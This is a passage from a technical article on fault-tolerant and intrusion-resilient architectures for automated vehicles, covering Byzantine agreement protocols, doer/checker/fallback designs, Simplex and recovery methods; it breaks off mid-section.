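A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. A sends its value to B, C and D, which each forward what they received to the other two and take the median of their three values. If A sends 2 and D is faulty, B receives 2 from A, 2 from C and an arbitrary value from D, so it uses 2. If A is faulty and sends 2, 10 and 32, the three healthy receivers exchange these values correctly and all use 10, even though that angle may be wrong.

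In general, tolerating *f* Byzantine faults takes at least 3*f* + 1 computers. This follows from the fact that three computers cannot guarantee agreement when one is faulty. If 3*f* computers were enough, three computers could each simulate *f* of them, and one faulty computer would make only *f* of the simulated computers faulty. The three could then reach agreement, which is impossible. Tolerating more faults also takes many more messages. With the basic method, distributing one value takes 9 messages among four computers, which can tolerate one fault, and 156 among seven, which can tolerate two.

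The method relies on three assumptions about the network, and each can fail in a car:

- Messages between healthy computers arrive unaltered. A broken cable violates this, and it then uses up one of the *f* faults.
- The receiver knows who sent a message. Basic CAN does not provide this. Lamport and colleagues recommend fixed lines, because a faulty switch could impersonate others. In modern cars, the controllers for different zones may communicate through a central vehicle computer, according to *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* (2024), so that computer must count as a possible traitor too.
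- The receiver can tell when a message is missing. This requires a maximum delay and synchronized clocks. An intruder who floods the network can make a healthy computer look silent.

With digital signatures, only three computers are needed if messages arrive on time. B and C can show each other that A signed both 2 and 32, and both can then use the same default value.

Many practical protocols use signatures and still need 3*f* + 1 computers, because they cannot rely on timely messages. A replica can't wait for everyone, since a faulty computer may never reply. It proceeds once 2*f* + 1 computers have voted for a value. Any two groups of that size have at least

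(2*f* + 1) + (2*f* + 1) − (3*f* + 1) = *f* + 1

members in common. At least one of these is healthy and votes only once, so two different values cannot both win.

### When three computers are enough

If a trusted voter in the steering motor receives every replica's output directly, 2*f* + 1 replicas are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones, because the *f* + 1 correct outputs outvote the *f* wrong ones. Triple modular redundancy is the case *f* = 1. The replicas don't need to reach agreement with each other on their outputs, but they still need the same inputs. If a sensor sends them different angles, healthy replicas can produce different outputs, and the voter may then have no majority.

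A small trusted component in each computer can also reduce the number of computers needed to 2*f* + 1. Among three computers, any two different pairs share only one computer, which could vote for both values if it is faulty. The trusted component prevents this by holding the signing key and a counter, and signing only one vote for each step. An intruder who controls the rest of the computer can withhold votes but cannot produce conflicting ones.

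Damysus, an agreement protocol from 2022, uses two such components. According to *Breaking Fault Lines* (2026), a checker tests whether a proposal is safe and ties each signed message to a step number that can only increase. An accumulator tracks the latest state the replicas have prepared, so that a new leader has to build on it. *Breaking Fault Lines* merges the two into one module for systems in which only some replicas have trusted hardware. This may well be true of cars, since their computers differ in price and age.

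Shoker and colleagues suggest using the hardware security modules that many ECUs already contain. Three computers are enough only if those modules resist attack. If someone extracts the key from one computer's module, that computer can vote for two different values, and the protocol no longer guarantees agreement.

### Conflicting readings without an attacker

An electrical fault can have the same effect as a computer that sends conflicting messages. Even replicas connected to the same wire may get different inputs, because one receiver may read a weak signal as a 1 and another may read it as a 0.

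NASA's *Test Stories* describes such a case from May 2008, during the fuelling of a Space Shuttle. One of the four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second one did too, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting, all four ended up with different data, although none was faulty. The cause was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to them. The crack weakened some bits, and because the computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, they lost different messages as the crack widened. NASA adds that four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but that their fault-handling software had a design error.

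A similar fault affected TTP/C, a time-triggered bus protocol developed for steering and braking by wire. Researchers bombarded a controller chip with heavy ions, and the system failed because of a Byzantine fault in several of the many thousands of runs. Typically, a corrupted timing register made the chip transmit slightly too early. Computers with fast clocks accepted the message while those with slow clocks rejected it, so the protocol stopped the two groups from communicating. Later chips protect these registers better, and a central bus guardian can also reduce the problem.

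Replicas can disagree even when nothing is broken. Suppose each takes the median of three angle sensors and excludes any sensor more than 0.5 degrees from its last result. The sensors read 1.55, about 2.0 and 2.45 degrees. One replica samples the middle sensor at 2.1 and excludes the lowest, while another samples it at 1.9 and excludes the highest. From then on they use different sensors and may compute different angles. NASA gives a general version of this example and warns that the disagreement can persist.

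### State machine replication

Engineers can use agreement on single values to replicate a whole program, a method called state machine replication. The replicas start in the same state, agree on the order of all requests, and execute them in that order. The receiver accepts a result that at least *f* + 1 replicas report, since at least one of them must be healthy.

The order in which replicas process requests matters because requests can conflict. Suppose a key fob sends "lock" just as the crash sensor sends "unlock". A replica that processes the fob's message last leaves the doors locked, while one that processes the crash sensor's message last leaves them unlocked.

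Execution must also be deterministic, meaning that the same state and request always give the same result. A program that reads its own clock, draws a random number or depends on which of two threads finishes first can produce different results on healthy replicas. Designers can avoid some of these differences by including the time or the random number in the request.

In HotStuff, a 2019 protocol, a leader collects requests into a block and the other replicas vote on it in several phases. If the leader fails, another replica takes over. The number of messages grows in proportion to the number of replicas, whereas in early practical protocols it grew with the square of that number. HotStuff needs 3*f* + 1 replicas to tolerate *f* faulty ones. Damysus builds on HotStuff but needs only 2*f* + 1 replicas and one fewer phase.

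### Intrusion Resilience Systems

Shoker and colleagues propose state machine replication for cars under the name Intrusion Resilience Systems. They base it on a zonal design, in which zone controllers connect to a central computer over a fast Ethernet backbone (*The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle*, 2026). Four zone controllers each run a copy of critical applications, such as door locking. When an application makes a request, an agreement module puts it in order with the requests from the other controllers. Each copy changes its state only after at least three of the four agree.

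Each controller runs a different vendor's AUTOSAR software. Applications can use different numbers of replicas, and unimportant ones can run without the module. Shoker and colleagues argue that replication costs less in cars than in data centres, because cars already run several copies of many functions, such as one for each door. They suggest door locks, windows and verifying software updates as suitable uses, all of which can tolerate some delay.

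The study measured only the agreement protocols. All replicas ran in separate containers on one desktop with a six-core Intel processor, and software imitated automotive Ethernet with a 0.4 ms delay. The protocols were set to tolerate one fault. The study reports using four replicas in all tests, although Damysus needs only three.

| Simulated Ethernet | HotStuff, time per request | Damysus, time per request | HotStuff, operations per second | Damysus, operations per second |
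|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 8–12 ms | 4–6 ms | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 Mbps | under 5.1 ms | down to 3 ms | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| 1,000 Mbps | under 4.51 ms | down to 3 ms | 8,000 | over 18,000 |

The times are averages for single requests under light load. The last two columns give the rates at which the delay stayed below 100 ms, with 400 operations in each block. Those operations carried no data beyond 40 bytes of overhead, so real requests would reduce the rates somewhat, especially at 10 Mbps.

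These results suggest that agreement can be fast enough for a car, but they came from a desktop processor, which is much faster than most ECUs. They are also averages, which are little help in estimating the slowest request, the one that matters most for a hard deadline. Shoker and colleagues did not run the four AUTOSAR implementations or let an intruder take over a replica. A compromised leader would probably hurt performance most, because it could delay its proposals until the other replicas timed out and replaced it.

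The design also doesn't protect actuators from a compromised controller. *Modern Middlewares for Automated Vehicles* explains that the small ECUs in each zone connect to that zone's controller. An intruder in the front-left controller could therefore send "unlock" directly to the front-left door, whatever the other three controllers have agreed. To prevent this, the lock would have to check for matching commands from at least two controllers.

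### Deadlines and PISTIS

HotStuff and Damysus keep healthy replicas from making conflicting decisions, even on a slow network. However, they assume only that messages eventually arrive, perhaps after repeated attempts, so a decision can be delayed indefinitely. A one-second delay in a door lock is a nuisance, but steer-by-wire tolerates an interruption of at most 50 ms, according to an estimate Rushby cites.

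Kozhaya, Decouchant and colleagues (2020), in *PISTIS*, designed a protocol with a fixed time limit. To compensate for lost messages, a computer resends its message every *d*, the maximum delay of a message that is not lost, for a period *T*, typically 8*d*. Receivers sign the message and pass it on. A computer accepts the message once it has 2*f* + 1 signatures, then spreads these signatures as proof for up to 2*T*. All healthy computers that remain active accept the message within 3*T*. If *d* is 1 ms and *T* is 8*d*, the limit is 24 ms.

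The limit cannot hold for a computer that has lost contact with the others, so each computer also sends regular heartbeat messages. If it does not collect 2*f* + 1 signatures, including its own, on a heartbeat within *T*, it becomes passive. It stops sending and accepting new messages but still relays those of others, and it may become active again once the network has recovered. The whole system shuts down if it can no longer meet the limit.

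PISTIS is therefore fail-safe rather than fail-operational. With four computers, three must stay in contact. If an intruder silences one and interference cuts off another, the remaining two stop as well, and a moving car then needs another way to stop safely.

In simulations with 25 computers, Kozhaya and colleagues found a negligible risk that a healthy computer would become passive, even when the network lost 40 per cent of messages. They calculated a worst-case delay of 25.6 ms, compared with 2,400 ms for a protocol from the 1990s. But they did not explicitly model bursts of losses, which an attacker would cause by flooding the network. Their work was also aimed at industrial plants and power grids with up to 1,000 computers, and they did not simulate a car with four.

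Even 24 ms is too slow for some steering functions. Poudel and Munir allowed 11.5 ms for the whole path from hand wheel to road wheels. PISTIS also does not put messages in order, so state machine replication needs another layer with a longer time limit.

Shoker and colleagues suggest testing PISTIS on CAN and on FlexRay, a faster automotive network. Classic CAN looks unsuitable. The shorter of the two signature types that Kozhaya and colleagues tested takes 71 bytes, so three signatures fill 27 CAN frames and occupy the bus for about 3.2 ms. With *d* at 1 ms, however, each computer would have to repeat its message every millisecond. A single FlexRay frame can hold all three signatures.

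*GeoShield* (2025) instead detects Byzantine faults and recovers from them within a limited time, so wrong outputs may get through briefly. The method is for systems spread over wide areas, but the idea could also suit a car, because a wrong steering command that lasts a few milliseconds hardly turns the wheels. Recovery would have to finish within the fault-tolerant time interval.

### Masking an attack or detecting it

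An intrusion detection system looks for signs of an attack. One type compares messages with known attacks, so it misses new ones. Another looks for unusual behaviour, but normal driving varies so much that false alarms are common. The possible reactions are crude, such as discarding messages or disconnecting an ECU. According to *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network*, most intrusion detection systems for in-vehicle networks are designed for CAN, so they may need considerable changes to protect the Ethernet links between zones.

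Replicas that vote can block an attack without recognising it. If one of four controllers sends "unlock" and the other three send "lock", the doors stay locked, whether a known virus, an unknown one or a flipped bit caused the false message. This is called masking, and it is the main argument for Intrusion Resilience Systems. Shoker and colleagues claim that it captures virtually all faults, even unknown ones.

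The claim holds only for wrong outputs from a minority of replicas. As Lamport and colleagues point out, agreement ensures that all replicas use the same input, but that input may be meaningless. If an intruder controls the key receiver and sends the same forged "unlock" command to all four replicas, they will agree to unlock the doors. Masking also doesn't remove the intruder, who can then try to break into a second replica.

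The two approaches therefore work better together. A replica that keeps losing votes is good evidence of an intrusion, probably better than a statistical anomaly in message timing. The car can then repair or restart that replica. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) covers repair but not masking. In its scenario, an attacker installs malicious firmware in an ECU through an update channel, a diagnostic device or a phone. The vehicle's computers check and restore their own and each other's software, but the ECU can send malicious commands until a check finds the malware.

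### Objections to replicated agreement

Four driving computers use much more energy than one. In the slow vehicle that Wan and colleagues studied, using four instead of one would cut the running time on one charge from 7.7 to about 4.6 hours. Replicating only small functions on existing controllers, as Shoker and colleagues suggest, uses far less energy but leaves perception and planning unprotected.

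Some vehicles lack enough independent inputs for a vote. In *HALO*, Harder, Kulkarni and Behl (2025) rejected voting on sensor data for their self-driving race car because most of its systems had too few sensors to reach a consensus (it had only two satellite receivers, for example) and the race rules forbade hardware changes. Instead, the software monitors itself for faults and switches to a more reliable source or stops the car.

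*On chip replication Look what the others did* describes an attempt to lower the cost by running a lightweight agreement protocol on a single programmable chip, with trusted hardware to prevent misuse of critical operations. The experiment used a real chip, whereas Shoker and colleagues used a simulation. But by Kopetz's rule, replicas on one chip form a single fault-containment unit.

Driving software is often not deterministic. Neural networks on parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding differences can lead healthy replicas to choose different paths. Diversity between the replicas makes this worse. Door locks avoid the problem because they have few states and need no such arithmetic. No one appears to have followed up the 2023 simulation with measurements on production ECUs.

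*A Survey on Fault Tolerance Techniques for Wireless Vehicular Networks* (Almeida, Rufino and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol by Sawade and others that lets cars agree with each other on a joint manoeuvre under Byzantine conditions. The protocol's evaluation simulated a platoon of only two vehicles. The 3*f* + 1 rule requires at least four vehicles to tolerate one that sends false messages, so the test mainly showed how the protocol copes with lost messages.

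The agreement software can itself be the shared weakness. In *Beyond the Whitepaper*, Wong, Kolegov and Mikushin (2024) report logic errors, concurrency bugs and cryptographic vulnerabilities from their work on real implementations of Byzantine agreement, including variants of HotStuff. A correct proof of the protocol does not prevent such mistakes in the code. If all four zone controllers run the same agreement module, an attacker who finds one flaw in it may be able to take over all four, even though every layer beneath it comes from a different vendor.

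## Primary, monitor and fallback computers

Replicated computers can vote on a decision that has one right answer, such as whether to lock a door. Voting can fail in path planning, which often has several right answers. If one planner passes a parked lorry on the left, another passes it on the right and a third stops behind it, all three plans may be safe, but none has a majority.

In the voting car described in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026), the voters send nothing in that case, and the car carries out a stop that it stored in advance. It therefore stops in traffic even though none of its computers is faulty. Identical planners would disagree less often, but they would share every bug and vulnerability.

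Checking a plan avoids this problem because the checker only has to establish that the plan is safe, not produce the same one. It can therefore accept either the left or the right path. In the pattern engineers call doer/checker/fallback, a complex computer drives, an independent one checks its output, and a simpler one stops the car if the check fails.

### One cycle of Kopetz's architecture

Kopetz proposed a version of this pattern for self-driving cars. According to TrustMotion, it consists of a Primary, a Monitor, a Fallback and a Decision System. The Primary, Monitor and Fallback are each one fault-containment unit, and the Decision System consists of two small ones. Drago and colleagues call the Primary the "SAE L2 System", a kind of system that normally needs a driver to watch it. In effect, the Monitor takes over the driver's job of watching the Primary, and the Fallback intervenes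 in the driver's place.

In the version that Drago and colleagues describe, a cycle runs as follows:

1. The Primary computes a path, as a series of timed waypoints, with matching commands for steering, motor and brakes. It sends them to the Monitor and to both Decision units.
2. At the same time, the Fallback computes a path that would bring the car to a safe stop, and sends it to the same receivers.
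3. Both Decision units send the Monitor a copy of what they received.
4. The Monitor checks both paths against its own model of the surroundings, and compares the copies with what it received directly.
5. The Monitor sends its verdicts to the Decision units. They forward the Primary's commands if the Monitor has approved them, and otherwise the Fallback's.
6. The actuators receive commands from both Decision units and select one set by a simple rule.

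The copies in step 3 protect against Byzantine faults. Without them, a faulty Primary could send a harmless path to the Monitor and a dangerous one to the Decision System.

Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 m/s) and the Primary fails to detect a lorry 60 metres ahead. The Monitor's own model contains the lorry, so the Monitor rejects the Primary's path and the Fallback takes over. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, which leaves 10 metres, or half a second, for the rejection and the switch. The Fallback runs all the time because a cold spare would still be starting up when the car hit the lorry.

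The Decision System is simple enough for designers to restrict how it can fail, for example by using lockstep cores that stop sending output when they disagree. Two units are enough only because of this restriction. If one unit stops sending output, the actuators follow the other, as with two self-checking pairs.

### What happens after a single failure

The table gives the outcome of each single failure, mostly based on Drago and colleagues' failure model. In a "controlled stop", the vehicle follows a path that a working computer keeps updating. In a "stored stop", it follows commands computed earlier, so it cannot react to anything that has changed since.

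| Failure | Reaction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Primary falls silent | Decision System forwards the Fallback's path | controlled stop |
| Primary plans an unsafe path | Monitor rejects it, Fallback takes over | controlled stop |
| Primary sends different paths to different receivers | Monitor finds the mismatch in the copies | controlled stop |
| Fallback falls silent or plans an unsafe path | Primary learns of the failure and plans a stop | controlled stop |
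| Monitor falls silent | neither path has approval | stored stop |
| Monitor rejects everything | neither path has approval | stored stop |
| Monitor rejects only the Primary | Fallback takes over | needless but controlled stop |
| Monitor approves everything | none while the Primary works | car drives on without protection |
| One Decision unit falls silent | actuators follow the other | car drives on |

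A Monitor that fails by approving everything shows no symptoms, so the fault is latent. Drago and colleagues assume that each complex computer fails once in 100,000 hours and that 30 per cent of those failures produce wrong output instead of silence. If every wrong-output failure made the Monitor approve everything and went undetected, the Monitor would be useless for an average of 1.5 per cent of a 10,000-hour driving life. The Primary would plan unsafe paths at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Combined, these figures give about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ catastrophic failures per hour, several times the 10⁻⁸ that TrustMotion suggests as a limit for the whole driving system.

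Regular tests reduce this risk. The car could send the Monitor a deliberately unsafe path and check that the Monitor rejects it. With one test an hour, the same calculation gives a risk of about 5 × 10⁻¹² per hour. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) uses a similar technique at a lower level. Its monitors send challenges that a computer must answer correctly. These challenges can detect memory and processor faults that a regular "still alive" message would not reveal.

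On these assumptions, a silent Monitor is a bigger problem. Drago and colleagues estimate that the stored stop has an 85 per cent chance of success. The Monitor falls silent at a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the 15 per cent of stops that fail would produce about 10⁻⁶ unsafe outcomes per hour, a hundred times TrustMotion's limit. Even a 99 per cent success rate would leave 7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, still above the limit. It would probably be safer to let the Fallback complete a controlled stop without a Monitor, since the chance that the Fallback also fails independently during a one-minute stop is only about 2 in 10 million.

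### What model checking can establish

Failures and messages can combine in too many ways to examine by hand. In model checking, engineers write a simplified model of the system, and a program works through every state the model can reach, including every message that a faulty unit might send. Wilfried Steiner, who wrote TrustMotion's article, first used this approach with Rushby and others in 2004 to check how a network starts up. He reports that such a search has shown Kopetz's architecture to be safe.

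That result assumes that a failed Primary, Monitor or Fallback may send any sequence of messages, which covers malicious software as well as broken chips. But it also assumes that the Decision units fail only in restricted ways and that no failure spreads from one unit to another. The guarantee cannot cover every pair of failures, because an unsafe Primary and a Monitor that approves everything can together cause a crash.

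A model of messages between computers does not include roads or cyclists. In such a model, a healthy Monitor presumably recognises an unsafe path by definition, whereas a real one must first detect the cyclist. TrustMotion describes the analysis as part of a toolbox that TTTech Auto, a supplier of vehicle safety technology, uses for its customers, so independent replication would be useful.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) proves properties of another design, in which a car has a nominal channel and a fallback channel. The switching logic runs in several control units instead of one central selector, and the system has three fallback modes in addition to normal operation. One reason for the extra modes is that the primary actuators can do more than the backup ones, so a fallback computer should use the primary actuators if they still work.

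Eberhart and colleagues (2023) extended a formal version of responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances, so that engineers can write proofs about designs with fallbacks. Such a proof shows what a controller guarantees if certain assumptions hold, for example that the car in front brakes no harder than a given limit. They applied the method to a car pulling over and tested the resulting design in experiments. An attacker who falsifies the measured distance to the car in front violates an assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies.

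### Simplex and a checkable obstacle detector

The pattern is related to Simplex, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s for control systems. Simplex combines a high-performance controller, which is too complex to verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify. The complex controller normally runs the system, but switching logic hands control to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover.

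For a car approaching an obstacle, the point of no return follows from its stopping distance. At speed *v*, with a switching delay *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, the simple controller must take over while the obstacle's distance *d* still satisfies

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *d*.

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle needs about 37 metres to stop. If the logic switches to the safety controller only when the obstacle is 30 metres away, the vehicle will hit it even if that controller works perfectly.

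Simplex is designed for different failures than Kopetz's architecture. Simplex treats the safety controller and the switching logic as correct because engineers have verified them, so it mainly protects against bugs in the complex software. If both controllers run on one chip, a hardware fault can stop both. Kopetz's design assumes that the Monitor and Fallback can fail too, so it needs separate hardware.

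A verified brake controller is little use if it does not know about the obstacle, and modern obstacle detectors are usually neural networks, which are very hard to verify. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, therefore applied the principle to perception. Alongside the neural networks runs an older lidar algorithm that groups neighbouring laser points into objects. As *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains, this algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

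*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the main system has missed and that endangers the car, the safety layer overrides the main system and stops.

The condition also sets a maximum safe speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. If, for illustration, *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, an obstacle 0.7 metres high is certain to be detected within 50 metres, and one 0.4 metres high within 20 metres. With the same delay and braking as before, the car can drive at up to about 84 km/h if it has to avoid only the taller obstacle, but 52 km/h if it also has to avoid the shorter one. An object lower than *b* is not certain to be detected at any speed.

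*Synergistic Simplex* notes that the safety layer checks only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and that its only response is a full stop, which can make the car overcautious. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adds that the original design assumes the vehicle's control capabilities are constant. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping from 84 km/h takes about 95 metres instead of 50. The landing study adapts the method to air taxis and replaces the fixed assumptions with ones that change during descent.

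The guarantee also depends on genuine lidar data. The geometric condition covers bugs and blind spots in the neural networks, because the older algorithm doesn't use those networks, but it doesn't cover attacks that blind the lidar or feed it false echoes.

### Several complete driving channels

A fallback that can only stop the car is cheap, but it ends the trip whenever it intervenes. Designers can instead provide several channels, each able to continue the journey. Terechko, Fu and colleagues, writing for the chip manufacturer NXP, observe that most designs with several channels switch only when a fault monitor detects a fault, such as a flipped bit or an illegal memory access. These monitors do not react if the computer works as designed but its perception software has never been able to recognise an overturned lorry.

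*The Safety Shell* (2023) addresses these functional insufficiencies. Several driving channels run in parallel, and an arbiter collects assessments of how risky and desirable each one is. At every time step, it selects the most preferred channel that is compatible with safety and comfort. For instance, if the preferred channel's path is rated high-risk, the arbiter can choose a channel that slows down and changes lane. The study simulated versions with up to three channels and compared the three-channel version with another three-channel design.

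The Safety Shell loses less availability when it switches, but its arbiter has a more complex task than Kopetz's Decision System. It must weigh risk against preference and avoid unnecessary switches, and it needs carefully chosen tuning parameters. This complexity makes the arbiter harder to verify and a more useful target for attackers. An intruder who could falsify the risk ratings might make it select a compromised channel without sending a command to the brakes.

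### The Autonomous working group's comparison

Carmakers rarely publish their designs in a form that allows comparison. The Autonomous, an industry community that TTTech Auto started in 2019, therefore set up a working group on safety and architecture in 2021. Its members included Audi, Arm, DENSO, NXP and the Swedish Royal Institute of Technology, according to TTTech Auto's *Major tech and automotive industry players establish cross-industry partnership for automated driving* (2022). Escuela, Stroud and colleagues published the group's report, *Safe Automated Driving: Requirements and Architectures*, in December 2023.

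Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024) summarises the group's findings. The group divided designs into monolithic designs with a single channel, symmetric designs with equal channels that vote, and asymmetric designs whose channels have different tasks. It judged them on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and safety when the system works as designed. It found that the most suitable designs combined a doer, a checker and a fallback. This pattern keeps the car under control after a failure and makes ASIL decomposition easier, because the checker can take on strict safety requirements that would be hard for the complex driving software to meet.

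These judgments were qualitative, and some participants had a stake in the outcome. TTTech Auto promotes Kopetz's architecture. Martin Törngren, who co-wrote the report, helped develop AD-EYE, another of the designs.

Drago and colleagues, two of whom work for TTTech Auto, later compared four designs from the report numerically for a level 4 system that drives on highways. They modelled voting, Kopetz's architecture, AD-EYE and a layered design in which the primary and the fallback each have their own checker. In AD-EYE, a supervisor continually sets limits within which the main channel may drive, but nothing checks the fallback's path.

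They used the same failure rates throughout and assumed that 12.5 per cent of the failures in complex computers have a common cause. For voting, they also varied how often healthy planners fail to form a majority. The table ranks the designs after 35,000 hours of operation without repairs, the end of the period studied.

| Design | Rank for avoiding an unsafe state | Rank for staying in operation |
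|---|---|---|
| Layered, two checkers | 1 | 3 |
| Kopetz's architecture | 2 | 5 |
| Voting, no majority once in 1,000,000 hours | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| AD-EYE | 4 | 4 |
| Voting, no majority once in 100,000 hours | 5 | 1 or 2 |
| Voting, no majority once in 10,000 hours | 6 | 6 |

Kopetz's architecture stays in operation for less time than voting because it starts an emergency stop after almost any single failure. At the assumed failure rates, about a quarter of cars would make such a stop within 10,000 driving hours. Voting lets the car keep driving with two healthy channels, but this exposes it to the next failure.

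The results for voting seem to support the working group. If voting fails to produce a majority just once in 10,000 hours, it drops from among the best to last for staying in operation. Independent planners that encounter parked lorries every day would probably disagree much more often than that.

However, the comparison is uneven. In the model, healthy planners can disagree with each other, but a Monitor rejects a safe path only if the Monitor has failed. A real Monitor builds its own picture of the road from its own sensors and software, and even a healthy one will sometimes reject a safe path because it detects an obstacle that isn't there. If this happened as often as healthy planners fail to form a majority, much of the advantage over voting could disappear.

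The ranking also depends on the period considered. If the car runs until it fails for good, AD-EYE has the highest chance of ending in a safe stop, followed by Kopetz's architecture, and the layered design drops to about the level of voting with one missing majority in 1,000,000 hours. A car that gets regular repairs never reaches that stage, so the earlier ranking is more relevant. Drago and colleagues describe their numbers as indicative, since nobody has checked them against real vehicles.

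Another of their results is relevant to attacks, although they did not model any. When they raised the share of failures that produce wrong output from 10 to 50 per cent, unsafe endings became clearly more likely in the layered design and somewhat more likely with voting, but the outcome hardly changed for Kopetz's architecture and AD-EYE. An intruder would usually prefer wrong output to silence, so a design that stops at the first failure has an advantage here.

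### Missed hazards and needless stops

Any Monitor can miss a hazard or reject a safe path, and stricter settings make it miss fewer hazards but reject more safe paths. In AD-EYE, for example, the main channel can drive dangerously without violating its limits if they are too wide. If they are too narrow, a healthy main channel keeps violating them and the car stops unnecessarily.

Needless stops are hard to avoid because the Monitor makes so many checks. At ten paths a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejected one safe path in a million and these errors were independent, the car would stop needlessly about every 28 hours. Requiring three rejections in a row would almost eliminate stops caused by isolated errors, but it would delay a necessary intervention by 0.2 seconds, or about 7 metres at 130 km/h. It also would not prevent stops caused by errors that persist, and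 a shadow may look like an obstacle for several seconds.

A sudden stop on a motorway is itself dangerous. Suppose, using invented but not absurd numbers, that the Primary plans a fatal path once in 10,000 hours, the Monitor misses 1 per cent of those paths, and one needless stop in 10,000 causes a death. The missed paths then cause 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. Needless stops cause only 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour if the car makes one every 1,000 hours, but that alone equals the EU's indicative figure for deaths from all causes. A stricter Monitor setting that halved the misses would save lives even if it made needless stops five times as frequent. Passengers might not tolerate the extra stops, and a manufacturer under pressure from complaints may loosen the settings.

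If a better Primary planned a fatal path only once in a million hours, the paths that the Monitor missed would cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and needless stops would become the larger danger. The Monitor's best setting therefore depends on how often the Primary plans a dangerous path, which is unpredictable under attack. An intruder in the Primary can plan a dangerous path at every opportunity and look for the kinds that the Monitor misses.

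### The pattern under attack

The design assumes that a faulty Primary may send anything, so the Monitor's checks also apply when an intruder controls only the Primary. The Monitor rejects a path into oncoming traffic whether a bug or an attacker produced it. But if it checks only for collisions, it would accept a safe path that the passengers don't want. A compromised Primary could then take them to the wrong town or drive at walking pace.

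The Decision System is a weaker point. Mechanisms such as lockstep restrict how it can fail, but lockstep does not detect an intruder's program, because both cores run it without any mismatch. The actuators accept commands from either Decision unit because designers expect a faulty one to fall silent. An intruder who takes over one of these units could therefore send false steering commands, even if the other four units are healthy. Designers can make such a takeover difficult by keeping the program small and storing it in read-only memory. They could also have the Primary, Fallback and Monitor attach authentication codes that the actuators check, so that a Decision unit could not forge commands or approvals.

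An attacker can also reach the Primary and the Monitor through something they share. If both depend on the same cameras, one false image may mislead both. If both use the same map and someone changes the limit on a 30 km/h street to 100, the Primary drives too fast and the Monitor accepts its speed. A single stolen update key may allow an attacker to replace both programs, and an attacker can use a shared network connection to get from one to the other. According to Fraunhofer, the working group saw sufficient independence between subsystems as a key challenge even without attackers, and took up how to argue that subsystems are independent enough as a follow-on topic.

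The single-failure assumption does not cover an attacker who controls two units. Random faults would defeat the design only if the Primary became unsafe while the Monitor happened to be useless. An intruder, however, can take over the Monitor first, let it work normally for months, and make it approve everything only after gaining control of the Primary. The hourly test with an unsafe path would not help much, because malicious software could recognise the test and give the expected answer.

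An attacker who controls none of the units can still flood the Monitor's network link, which can prevent its verdicts from arriving and trigger a stored stop. If the same attack works on every car of a model, it could halt thousands at once. Letting the Fallback finish the trip to the roadside without a Monitor would make each stop safer, as calculated above for accidental failures. However, an intruder who already controlled the Fallback would then only have to block the Monitor's verdicts and disable the Primary to drive the car unchecked.

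A Monitor that can only send a yes or a no is less useful to an attacker than one with more control over other units. In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, a monitoring layer can quickly pause the virtual machines that run the driving functions. This helps contain a fault, but it also lets an intruder in that layer turn the functions off. TTTech Auto's *Enabling safe self-driving cars by using monitors* lists how to build monitors and which interfaces they may have to other units as open research questions.

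The safest Monitor would have its own sensors, its own keys and no radio connection. But the manufacturer could then repair a flaw in it only at a workshop, and every car of that model would have the same known weakness until its next visit. The overlap and competition between safety and security is another of the working group's follow-on topics.

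## Restarting, recovering and stopping safely

Once a fallback computer has taken over, a further failure may leave the car with nothing to steer it, so the car must restore the failed part or stop soon. Restarting the part often works after a random fault, because the disturbance that caused the fault has usually passed. After an attack, however, the intruder can come back through the same flaw once the part has restarted.

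### Four ways to recover

Rollback returns a program to a state it saved earlier, known as a checkpoint, and repeats the work done since. Suppose a steering controller saves its state every 10 ms, and a bit flip changes its target angle from 2 to 32 degrees. If a check finds the error before the next save, the controller reloads 2 degrees and carries on, but after that save the checkpoint also contains 32 degrees. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping several checkpoints and testing each one before use.

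Rollback cannot undo what the car has already done. At 20 m/s, a state saved 100 ms ago gives a position that is 2 metres out of date. Forward recovery instead builds a new state from current information, for example by discarding the stored angle and reading the sensor again. This suits control loops, which replace most of their data every few milliseconds. It is less useful for information the sensors can't supply again, such as the last known speed of a cyclist who is now behind a van.

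A restart reloads the program from permanent storage. This clears flipped bits, hangs and any malware that exists only in working memory, but it does not fix the vulnerability that let the malware in. The fault may also return. For example, a program that crashed on a corrupted value will crash again if it reads the same value from storage when it starts.

The car can also transfer the function to a hot spare, which then needs the function's current state.

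### Moving a motor controller in five milliseconds

In *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance in Inherently Redundant Fail-Operational Systems*, Dörr, Sandmann and colleagues from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and two industrial partners designed a way for each of two computers to take over if the other fails. Their example is a car with an electric motor in each front wheel and one ECU per motor. If the left ECU fails, the right one controls both motors, using capacity that is normally idle or taken up by tasks it can suspend.

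A small proxy unit sits between each motor and the two ECUs. It forwards commands and keeps a copy of the ECU's state variables. A transfer works as follows:

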